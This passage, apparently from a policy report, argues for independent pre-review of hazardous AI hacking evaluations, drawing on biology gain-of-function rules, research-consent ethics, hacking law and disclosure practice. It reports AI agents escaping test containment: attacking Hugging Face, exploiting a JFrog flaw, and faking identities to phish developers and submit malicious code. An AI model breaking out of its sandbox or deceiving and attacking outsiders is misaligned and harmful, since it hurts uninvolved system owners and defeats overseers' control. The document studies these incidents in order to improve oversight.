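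The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a new framework. An HHS agency that wanted to fund work "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen had to send the proposal to the department for a second review. In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced this framework and the older DURC rules with a single policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

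It never did. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

### The rules now in force

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, contrasts this focus on outcomes with earlier rules built around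 a limited list of pathogens. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes can still get funding, but only after review. The lead scientist checks whether the proposal meets the definitions and attests to the result in writing. If the work may qualify, the scientist and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five qualified members with no conflict of interest. If an agency then considers funding the project, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work within permitted limits.

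A single outside body reviews these documents for the whole government, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. It must name its members and report publicly each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects fall outside the rules, which gives them a reason to answer honestly.

After approval, the institution's committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report this can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years.

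These rules don't directly govern AI evaluations. They cover government-funded biology research, and they allow purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biology projects.

The new system also has no track record yet, so AI evaluators can borrow its design but have no evidence that it works. The government was supposed to set up the outside review body by October 18 and issue guidance to institutions by November 17. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, stated in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* that work already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*,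 a running list of rule changes, still listed the pause in mid-November.

### Would a safer method do?

Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) offer the most useful idea for AI evaluators in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They start from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment promise results no other method can provide and that its risks not exceed its humanitarian importance. Lipsitch and Galvani argue that these principles apply with even more force when an experiment endangers people who never agreed to take part.

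They also estimate the risk. American laboratories at the second-highest safety level have roughly two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one infection is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.002)^100 ≈ 18%

If each infection has a 10% chance of spreading widely, the chance of a wide outbreak is about 2%. Lipsitch and Galvani also cite models that put the chance of an outbreak from one infection between 5% and 60%, which would make the final figure about 1% to 11%. Whoever picks the chance for a single infection largely decides the result, so Lipsitch and Galvani want an impartial assessment that isn't dominated by the people who perform or fund the research.

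American rules already contained a version of the test. HHS would fund certain bird flu experiments only if there were "no feasible alternative methods to address the same scientific question" at less risk. Lipsitch and Galvani thought this was too narrow and asked whether safer work could deliver the same public health benefit, even by answering a different question. Their alternatives include computer models, experiments on parts of a virus and studies of strains to which people already have some immunity.

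Evans (2018) makes a related criticism in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, arguing that the 2017 framework's rule on alternatives overlooks how different experiments can promote the same values. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from 2016, explains that a reviewer should therefore count only the benefit a dangerous study adds beyond what safer studies would provide, and compare that with the added risk.

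Safer methods have limits. Lipsitch and Galvani accept that fully understanding how a virus spreads will eventually require studying whole viruses. Researchers who evaluate AI hacking have an advantage, because they can often study a whole attack on an isolated copy of a network.

The 2026 policy requires a weighing of risks and benefits, and changes to experiments that keep them out of the banned category, but it does not make funding conditional on the absence of a safer method. This makes it a worse model for AI evaluations than the earlier approach, because the question of whether a safer method exists is the part that transfers best.

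### The same questions for a cyber evaluation

Such a review first needs a trigger. A hacking test could require review if an agent with reduced safeguards can reach computers the evaluator does not control, or if the test may produce a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in widely used software. AISI's July test, which had open internet access, would apparently have met the first condition.

The tests that Irregular ran would probably have escaped review, because Anthropic believed they were offline and would have written that on the form. A trigger for reviewing cyber tests therefore has to depend on a check of the actual network. Random audits would help too. Suppose auditors check a quarter of all tests declared offline and always find an open connection if there is one. If the same mistake affects four tests, they have a 68% chance of finding it, and if it affects ten, a 94% chance.

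If AISI had been required to weigh risk and benefit in writing, it would have had to state its reasons for open access. An evaluator can estimate the risk with the laboratory formula, using runs in place of laboratory-years. At Irregular's reported ceiling of 1 incident in 10,000 simulations, 2,000 simulations carry the same 18% risk as ten laboratories working for a decade.

The estimate would still have been poor for AISI, where agents went out of scope in 8% of runs. But a reviewer could have asked whether AISI's risk assessment, made for weaker models, still applied to the models under test. Under the biology policy, a scientist must stop and report if a change in the work or its context raises the risk. A similar rule for hacking tests would count a much stronger model as such a change.

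The next question is whether a safer method would work, and its wording matters. An evaluator who asks "What can this model do on the open internet?" rules out every sealed alternative in advance. A broader question starts from the decision that the result will inform. If a simulated network with a local library of tools would lead to the same choice of safeguards, the evaluator doesn't need the internet connection. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so a reviewer would have had good reason to ask why this one was different.

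The rule about stopping might have helped most at OpenAI. If the team had been required to stop and notify someone outside it within 24 hours of the June 27 alert, a new person could have reviewed the alert about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But such a rule only works if responders recognise the danger, so it would need to name easily identified events, such as an agent taking control of a machine outside its sandbox, so that nobody has to judge their importance at the time.

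### Where the comparison breaks down

A company can patch its software and replace stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. The worst likely result of most hacking tests is much less serious than a pandemic, so a lighter review than the one for dangerous biology research is reasonable. Still, nobody can take back leaked private data, and a patch only protects owners who install it.

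A more important difference is that an evaluation usually measures an ability the model already has. Refusing a gain-of-function experiment may prevent a dangerous microbe from ever existing, but if a reviewer refuses a hacking test, the developer may still release the model, knowing less about it. A review that delays tests but not releases would therefore have the same drawback as AISI's pause after its July incident.

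Evaluations sometimes create a new danger. GPT-6 Astra's browser exploits did not exist until OpenAI's tests led the model to write them. Anyone who stole such an exploit could copy it for free and use it the same day, whereas a stolen microbe is of little use without a laboratory and some skill. The difference is smaller for genetic data, which is also easy to copy, and Lipsitch and Galvani warn that publishing it can help poorly regulated laboratories repeat the work. A review of an AI evaluation should therefore cover who may keep and read the results as well as how the test will run.

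A biology board may review one project that lasts for years, but no board could review thousands of AI evaluation runs individually, many of which finish within hours. A board could instead approve a test design and its network once, then review them again when the evaluator changes the model, the tools or the connections.

Enforcement would also have to work differently, because American biology rules rely on the threat of losing federal money. According to the new policy, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need research grants to run an evaluation, so a law or contract would have to require the review, or the companies would have to agree to it.

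### Slow, vague and inconsistent

Critics of biology oversight have plenty of evidence that it is slow. The 2014 pause lasted three years. NIH suspended funding for potentially dangerous projects in 2025 and still had the flagged work on hold in November 2026. Once the new system is running, its normal 90-day review will still be far too long for AI, where Irregular usually has two or three days to finish an evaluation. Even the policy's expedited review takes up to 30 days, and by then a developer may already have released the model.

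The complaint about vagueness is just as old. GAO found in 2023 that HHS had never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so funding agencies could interpret the phrase differently and HHS could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. HHS had not fixed this by December 2025. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus, partly for being clearer, but was disappointed that the public would get little detail about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2024).

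The 2026 policy has revived the argument. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the policy's definitions broad and the line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" research ambiguous. According to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks its implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees the policy as an attempt to chill all kinds of research on infectious disease. The policy is also inconsistent, giving agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another.

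Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, points out that the old HHS panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The panel may have been a formality, or scientists may not have proposed work they expected it to reject. It is hard to tell which, because the funding agencies chose what the panel saw and the department disclosed so little about the panel. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* quotes the auditors' finding that "little is known about the composition" of the panel, so outsiders could not judge its expertise.

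Not all of this carries over to hacking. Biology reviewers have to predict whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous, and experts can honestly disagree about that. An engineer can check in minutes whether a test machine can reach the internet, so a cyber rule for tests with an open connection could be much clearer than the biology rules. A rule for sealed tests would be harder to write, because a reviewer has to predict whether a model can break out, and OpenAI's staff got that wrong.

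GAO's criteria for good oversight offer a way to compare the options. Its auditors use them in fields such as nuclear safety, where accidents are unlikely but can do great harm. Under these criteria, the overseer should be independent of the people it oversees, have enough expertise and be able to carry out reviews. It should also share key information with those affected and have the power to enforce its rules.

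### What AI companies have now

Developers already have internal safety committees. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews evidence about a model's abilities and advises leadership on safeguards. Such a committee has the expertise and can act quickly, but it isn't independent. Its main job is to judge models and their safeguards, so reviewing the design of every hazardous test would be a new task.

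Outside assessors have recently gained closer access to AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. These groups may publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors at both companies are more independent than a company committee and probably know more about AI agents than a government board would, but neither company is known to have given them the power to stop a test before it starts.

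An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a classified US government process for measuring how well AI models can hack, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A model that crosses a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the developer may then give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the scheme gives the government no authority to delay a release.

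This framework concerns the government's own measurements of a model. Nothing public suggests that officials approve the tests a developer or its contractor plans to run. The government's tests could be hazardous too, and outsiders cannot check how the government contains them because it has not disclosed the threshold, the methods or the reporting rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies will see the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

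Some secrecy is sensible, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it what to try. But the government could withhold the tasks and still publish its containment rules, the names of its reviewers and a yearly count of incidents. The biology policy requires the outside review body to report on its recommendations each year while protecting sensitive information, but the AI framework has no comparable public commitment.

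The US government can still intervene when rules are voluntary. Forlini also recounts that in June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. But that intervention applied to finished models and would not have addressed a badly designed test inside a company.

The newest element is the outside auditors promised under the White House accord, a group of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire these auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The standards could require an auditor to confirm that someone reviews hazardous tests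 in advance, but it is not yet clear whether they will cover evaluations at all.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | What they review | Do they approve test designs in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committees | Company staff | A model's abilities and safeguards | Not as a stated duty |
| Embedded assessors | Outside organisations, by agreement with the company | Matters within an agreed scope | No such power announced |
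| US voluntary framework | Federal government | The hacking ability of models that developers submit | No sign that they do |
| Auditors under the accord | Outside firms that the companies hire | To be settled | Not yet known |
| Exceptions for internet access | Anthropic for its testers; AISI for its own tests | Requests to connect a test to the internet | Yes, for this part of the design |

The last row is closest to biology's advance review, but the body that grants the exception also wants the test result. Anthropic is at least separate from the contractor that asks for an exception. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has said that an outsider must agree to one.

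Embedded assessors could fill this gap faster than a new government board. They already work with the companies, so they could examine an unusual test in a day or two, starting with the few test designs that combine reduced safeguards with a route to other people's computers. They would need the power to reject a test, and the company would have to publish any decision to overrule them. They would also need to stay independent of the tests they approve. METR, for example, is investigating Anthropic's four incidents, and it would now be judging its own work if it had approved those tests beforehand.

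## Consent, legal authority and the disclosure of flaws

A review board can approve a hacking test, but only the owners of the computers that the agent might reach can give permission for access. Nobody had asked the owners of the systems that AI agents attacked in 2026. Computing researchers had worked out many of their duties to such owners long before they had AI agents to test.

### Consent in computing research

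The best-known statement of these duties is *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts the Belmont Report, a 1979 ethics guide for medical and behavioural research, for research on computers and networks.

*The Menlo Report* has four principles. Respect for persons means that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to, and that researchers also consider people the study affects who are not its subjects. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits systematically. Justice means sharing the burdens fairly and not choosing targets for convenience. *The Menlo Report* added the fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and answer for what they do.

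Ethics boards had usually asked whether a study had human subjects. A study of a computer could seem to have none, even if thousands of people depended on the machine. Dittrich and colleagues wanted boards to ask instead whether the work could harm people, a question that suits a hacking test better.

People give informed consent when they know the risks, understand them, and can refuse or withdraw without penalty. Consent to one use doesn't cover another, so a company's agreement to an attack by human penetration testers doesn't extend to one by an unreleased model with its safeguards off. One member of a group can't consent for the rest. When it is impractical for researchers to ask every user, the company that runs the network may sometimes consent on the users' behalf.

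Consent is simplest when owners test their own systems. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, tried out Mythos Preview across its live infrastructure. But a mistake could still have harmed customers who hadn't consented. Students and staff face the same risk when a university lets agents attack its network, and rules against disruptive actions exist partly to protect them.

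An American ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver won't harm anyone's rights, the research could not practicably go ahead without it, and the researchers tell participants afterwards where appropriate. A planned attack on an unwilling company would not qualify, because the risk would be more than minimal. The research could usually go ahead without a waiver too, because the evaluator could attack a copy of the company's systems.

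*The Menlo Report* discusses a case that closely resembles running an AI agent in a sandbox. A researcher runs live malicious software to see how criminals control it, and the software might infect someone else's computer despite several layers of protection. The report doesn't forbid this, but would weigh the risk against the value of the knowledge, taking into account the infections that users already face every day. That last consideration does less to justify the risks of AI evaluations, because one more accidental infection may add little to the danger from malicious software already in circulation, whereas OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face without the test.

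Researchers should also prepare for harm by listing people to contact and planning for the worst case. If they can't reach everyone affected, they can notify a service provider that is able to help, as AISI did after its July test. According to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that compared the summer's incidents, the institute told the software-hosting platform GitHub before publicly describing the test. GitHub suspended the agent's account, helped to remove what it had left behind and notified the affected users.

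The duty to protect people's data continues after the test. A transcript of a break-in may contain the victim's passwords or its customers' details, and *The Menlo Report* recommends that researchers protect such records for as long as they keep them, then destroy them. But investigators need the transcripts as evidence, so an evaluator should keep them until the inquiries are over and restrict who can read the personal data.

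### The Minnesota patches

An earlier experiment by University of Minnesota researchers showed the risks of testing software maintainers without their consent. In August 2020, according to a timeline quoted by Machek (2021) on the Linux developers' mailing list, the researchers sent patches to the Linux kernel's developers under false identities. These "hypocrite commits", as the researchers called them, looked like helpful fixes but deliberately introduced flaws. The researchers wanted to find out whether a malicious contributor could slip weaknesses into open-source software this way.

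The experiment caused an uproar in April 2021, when the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university. Kernel developers then had to recheck the university's earlier work. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the flawed code reached the main version of Linux. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". According to *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Linux Foundation's advisory board recommended an internal review process for patches and a guide to good practice for researchers.

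The university's ethics board did not prevent any of this. A discussion on the website MetaFilter, *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), suggests that the researchers and the board decided that sending bad code to maintainers was not an experiment on humans. If so, they made the mistake that *The Menlo Report* had warned about eight years before the patches were sent.

To a maintainer, the AISI case would have looked much like the Minnesota one. A stranger with a false identity offered code with something harmful hidden in it, and the maintainer had to spend time working out what was happening. The agent was more aggressive than the Minnesota researchers. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that it also invented supporters and emailed developers under false names.

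The people responsible behaved differently, however. The Minnesota researchers planned the deception and chose whom to deceive. They could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers, as companies do when they send fake phishing emails to test their staff. AISI didn't choose the maintainer and didn't know what its agent was doing, so it had no opportunity to ask. But it was careless, because it had given agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. It could have foreseen that they might contact strangers, even if it didn't expect this kind of deception.

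AISI's obligations to the maintainer afterwards did not depend on intent. Whether a person or an agent sent the bad code, the maintainer needs to know which contributions to distrust and which accounts were fake. AISI would also have less of an excuse if it ran the same test again with the same settings, because it would be knowingly exposing strangers to a risk they hadn't accepted.

### When access without permission is a crime in America

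The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also contains offences for fraud and damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) noted in *AI Gone Rogue*, an August legal alert, that no court had yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system, rather than a person, breaks in.

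Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. This is a serious obstacle, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have told an agent to attack an outsider. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to the current law on unauthorised access for a charge.

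Others find that hard to accept. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like a confession if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But while a court can ask what an employee knew and intended, it has no settled way to attribute an agent's reasoning to the company that ran it.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI and privacy, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know, because the others have been warned. This is a good argument that companies now know agents sometimes attack outsiders, but the CFAA requires more specific knowledge, such as knowing that an agent is inside a particular company's database. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if staff saw such an attack under way and let it continue.

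Cohen and colleagues think a clause about recklessness might help. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and so "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. As worded, though, the clause requires recklessness only for the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

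Their two precedents have the same weakness: both defendants deliberately sent out the software, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic didn't send their agents to the victims. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had purposely released a self-copying program designed to enter other people's machines. It spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, a 2021 case, the carmaker had deliberately sent the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car, and the court decided only that the customer had adequately alleged intent.

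The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a more recent ruling, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the court held that when an AI agent helps a person use a website, the person accesses the site. The ruling depended on the facts, perhaps including whose device communicated with the site. If other courts extended it to evaluations, they might treat the evaluator as the one who accessed the victim's system, though they would still have to consider what the evaluator knew.

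This uncertainty would not protect an evaluator who deliberately sent an agent to attack an unwilling company, because the evaluator would intend the access and know that the owner had not allowed it. American law therefore leaves very little room for live exploitation without consent, however it treats accidents.

### The good-faith research policy

Security researchers have some protection. In May 2022 the U.S. Justice Department directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings mainly to improve the security of that kind of device or service, or of the people who use it.

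An AI evaluation fits this definition poorly because the evaluator wants to learn about the model, and any benefit to the system under attack is secondary. An agent that takes customer data while searching for a flag isn't investigating a flaw so that somebody can fix it. An evaluator could design a live test that meets the definition, but it would have to choose a suitable system, avoid harm and plan to report the flaws. After doing all that, it would have little reason not to ask the owner for permission.

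The policy also gives researchers limited legal protection. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reports lawyers' advice that researchers can't use it as a defence in court and that it doesn't stop anyone from suing them.

### Civil claims and a proposed law

Victims may be able to sue more easily than prosecutors could bring charges. A claim under the CFAA still requires a violation of the act, but a negligence claim doesn't. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that an AI company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which could become easier if such incidents become more common. Kajunju's point about repeated warnings is therefore more useful in a negligence case than in a criminal one.

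Breach of contract could be an even simpler claim. Lowenstein Sandler suggests it may be the most immediate one when an agent breaks a platform's rules, and GitHub reportedly confirmed that this happened in the AISI case. But such a claim would help the platform more than the maintainer the agent tried to deceive.

A bill from two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage, according to a Taiwanese report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The same report says a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known,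 that its agent was able to hack.

A developer that runs hacking evaluations knows what its agent can do, so its liability would depend on its safeguards. Without the words "should have known", a developer could reduce its legal risk by not testing its models.

The June 2026 executive order on AI told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. For now, companies can prepare by keeping better records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to write down, before they reduce a model's safeguards, what risks they considered, how they planned to contain the model and who approved the decision. Such a record could help a company defend itself against a claim of recklessness, but it could also hurt the company if staff wrote down a serious risk and went ahead without dealing with it.

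### British law and AISI

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives even less protection to researchers with good motives. NCC Group, a security company that campaigns to change the law, complains that it prohibits all unauthorised access regardless of intent or motive. A researcher who enters a system to warn its owner can commit the same basic offence as someone who enters it to steal.

Whatever their motive, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. AISI's staff apparently did not know what their agents were doing until the alert on July 28, so a charge under that offence looks unlikely. But nobody has tested the point in court, and the government has said little about it. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police. AISI had briefed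 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it found the problem, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

Campaigners want Parliament to add a legal defence for legitimate research. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records a February debate in which the opposition proposed a government review of whether one is needed. In May the government announced plans to amend the act, but The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites people briefed on the plans who said most researchers' legal position would not change. Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly want a broader public-interest defence so that defenders can use AI tools without fear of prosecution.

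Even a broad defence might not suit AI evaluators. It would help someone who investigates a system for the public good and can explain why. An evaluator whose agent accidentally attacked a stranger's system could not give that explanation, and would instead rely on not having known about the attack.

### The European inquiries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, so the European Commission can examine a company's precautions without having to prove that anyone intended a crime.

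In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first such requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

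*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked the two companies, among other things, whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. If the Commission found a violation, it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

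Lawyers dispute whether the act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the exemption covers everything that happens in a company's tests, the Commission has little to investigate. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The act might also apply to some models and not others, since the exemption doesn't cover a model already on the market.

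The exemption has an exception that could matter a great deal for live testing. Under Article 2(8), the act still covers testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to stay inside a simulation, so they can argue that their tests don't meet this definition. An evaluator who planned an attack on a working network would find that harder to argue. On this reading, a carefully planned live test would, oddly, carry more legal duties than a sealed test that escaped containment. The Commission can avoid this result by treating containment as part of a developer's ordinary duty to manage risk.

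### How coordinated disclosure works

An evaluator may learn of flaws that their owners don't know about, whether or not an agent has used them against anyone. Security researchers usually handle this through coordinated disclosure, which keeps the details private until somebody has had a chance to fix the flaw. The steps are roughly as follows:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and reports it privately to whoever maintains the software.
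2. The maintainer reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix, often with the finder's help.
3. The maintainer releases the fix and tells users to install it.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, often after giving users some time to update.

If many companies use the same component, a coordinating body can contact all of them so that the first to publish a fix doesn't expose the rest.

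Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, sets the best-known time limit for fixing a flaw. It publishes the details after 90 days if nobody has fixed the flaw. If a fix arrives in time, the team normally publishes 30 days after the fix. When attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days for a fix, because secrecy then mostly protects the attackers.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of publication prompts companies to fix flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The data came from the early 2000s, when software companies handled security quite differently, so the exact figure may no longer hold.

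A patch also carries a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that attacks jumped when a company patched a previously undisclosed flaw, then gradually declined. Owners who updated slowly were the ones in danger. Models that can turn a known flaw into an exploit within hours leave them even less time to update.

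### The dispute over publishing exploits

Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether to publish a working exploit along with the description of a flaw. Supporters said companies ignored private reports and dismissed flaws as theoretical until someone proved otherwise in public. A published exploit also lets owners check whether their systems are vulnerable. Opponents replied that it lets people carry out attacks they could never have developed themselves. *The Menlo Report* is closer to the opponents' view and warns that criminals may benefit first because they can act faster than the people who must fix the software.

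AI weakens the opponents' argument in one respect. If an attacker can give a model a description of the flaw and get an exploit back, withholding the exploit gains defenders less time than it used to. But this also makes the description more dangerous, so whoever finds the flaw has more reason to delay publishing both until users have updated.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for flaws that their models find in other people's software. Both companies report flaws privately first. OpenAI's 2025 policy leaves the disclosure date open by default, on the grounds that AI may find complicated flaws that take longer to fix. Anthropic's 2026 policy generally keeps to the 90-day limit. An open timetable helps volunteers who maintain software in their spare time, but it puts less pressure on companies that are reluctant to act.

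### A flaw that agents had already used

Unusually, agents in the July incident at OpenAI had been exploiting the flaw before any person knew it existed. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, a day after staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service.

The disclosure came very soon after the staff discovered the flaw, but ten days after the agents first used it. During those ten days, JFrog's other customers were running software with a weakness that OpenAI's agents could exploit. A human researcher who finds a flaw knows about it immediately, but an evaluator has to find it in the agents' records. Prompt disclosure therefore depends on a person or a reliable monitor reading those records while the test is running.

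Reporting the flaw did not make the software safe, either. Two days later, the agents were using a different flaw in it. When a model has broken a program once, the model's developer should probably expect more flaws and look for them before relying on that program again to contain the model.

### Who may know about a flaw

Anthropic faced a different problem with Mythos, which it announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to about 50 large organisations for defensive work. The programme, Project Glasswing, required participants to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic said the participants had asked for this.

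A company has good reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in its own network. But the participants could also find flaws in software used by thousands of smaller organisations, which had no access to Mythos and no way to learn what it had found. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks.

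Anthropic then loosened the rules. Computing reports that participants may now share findings with other companies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they disclose them responsibly. This is better for everyone outside the programme, but sharing is optional. An organisation that fixes its own copy of a shared component and tells nobody would still be within the rules as reported. A duty to tell the maintainer would close that gap without requiring the organisation to reveal weaknesses in its own network.

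### HAWK

A finder sometimes has little reason to wait before disclosing a flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on July 28, 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

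The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64, for example, would reduce the work of breaking a key from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, or by a factor of roughly 18 billion billion. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

Nobody had deployed the HAWK signature method, so delaying publication by 90 days would have protected no users. Publication also kept a weak method from becoming a standard. The decision would have been much harder if banks and phones had already relied on HAWK, because replacing a signature method everywhere can take years.

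The case also shows how much an evaluator can learn about a model's ability without breaking into anything. Mythos Preview produced a mathematical result that experts could check on paper, and the designers didn't need to see a forged signature on a real document before acting.

### Does a report need a working exploit?

A written explanation is less reliable for ordinary software. Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview and found that it still raised many false alarms that people had to review, especially in C and C++ programs. In the university study, nearly half of the reports from one version of the agents were also invalid. A model that can write an exploit and run it against a copy of the software can catch many of its own mistakes before a maintainer sees them.

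An invented example shows how much work this could save. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are real, and a maintainer needs two hours to check each one. The maintainer spends 2,000 hours, or ten hours per real flaw. Now suppose the finder first tries to demonstrate each flaw, which confirms 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. The maintainer receives 220 reports, 180 of them real, and spends 440 hours, or about two and a half hours per real flaw. However, 20 real flaws go unconfirmed, so the finder should send the more serious unconfirmed flaws separately, labelled as such.

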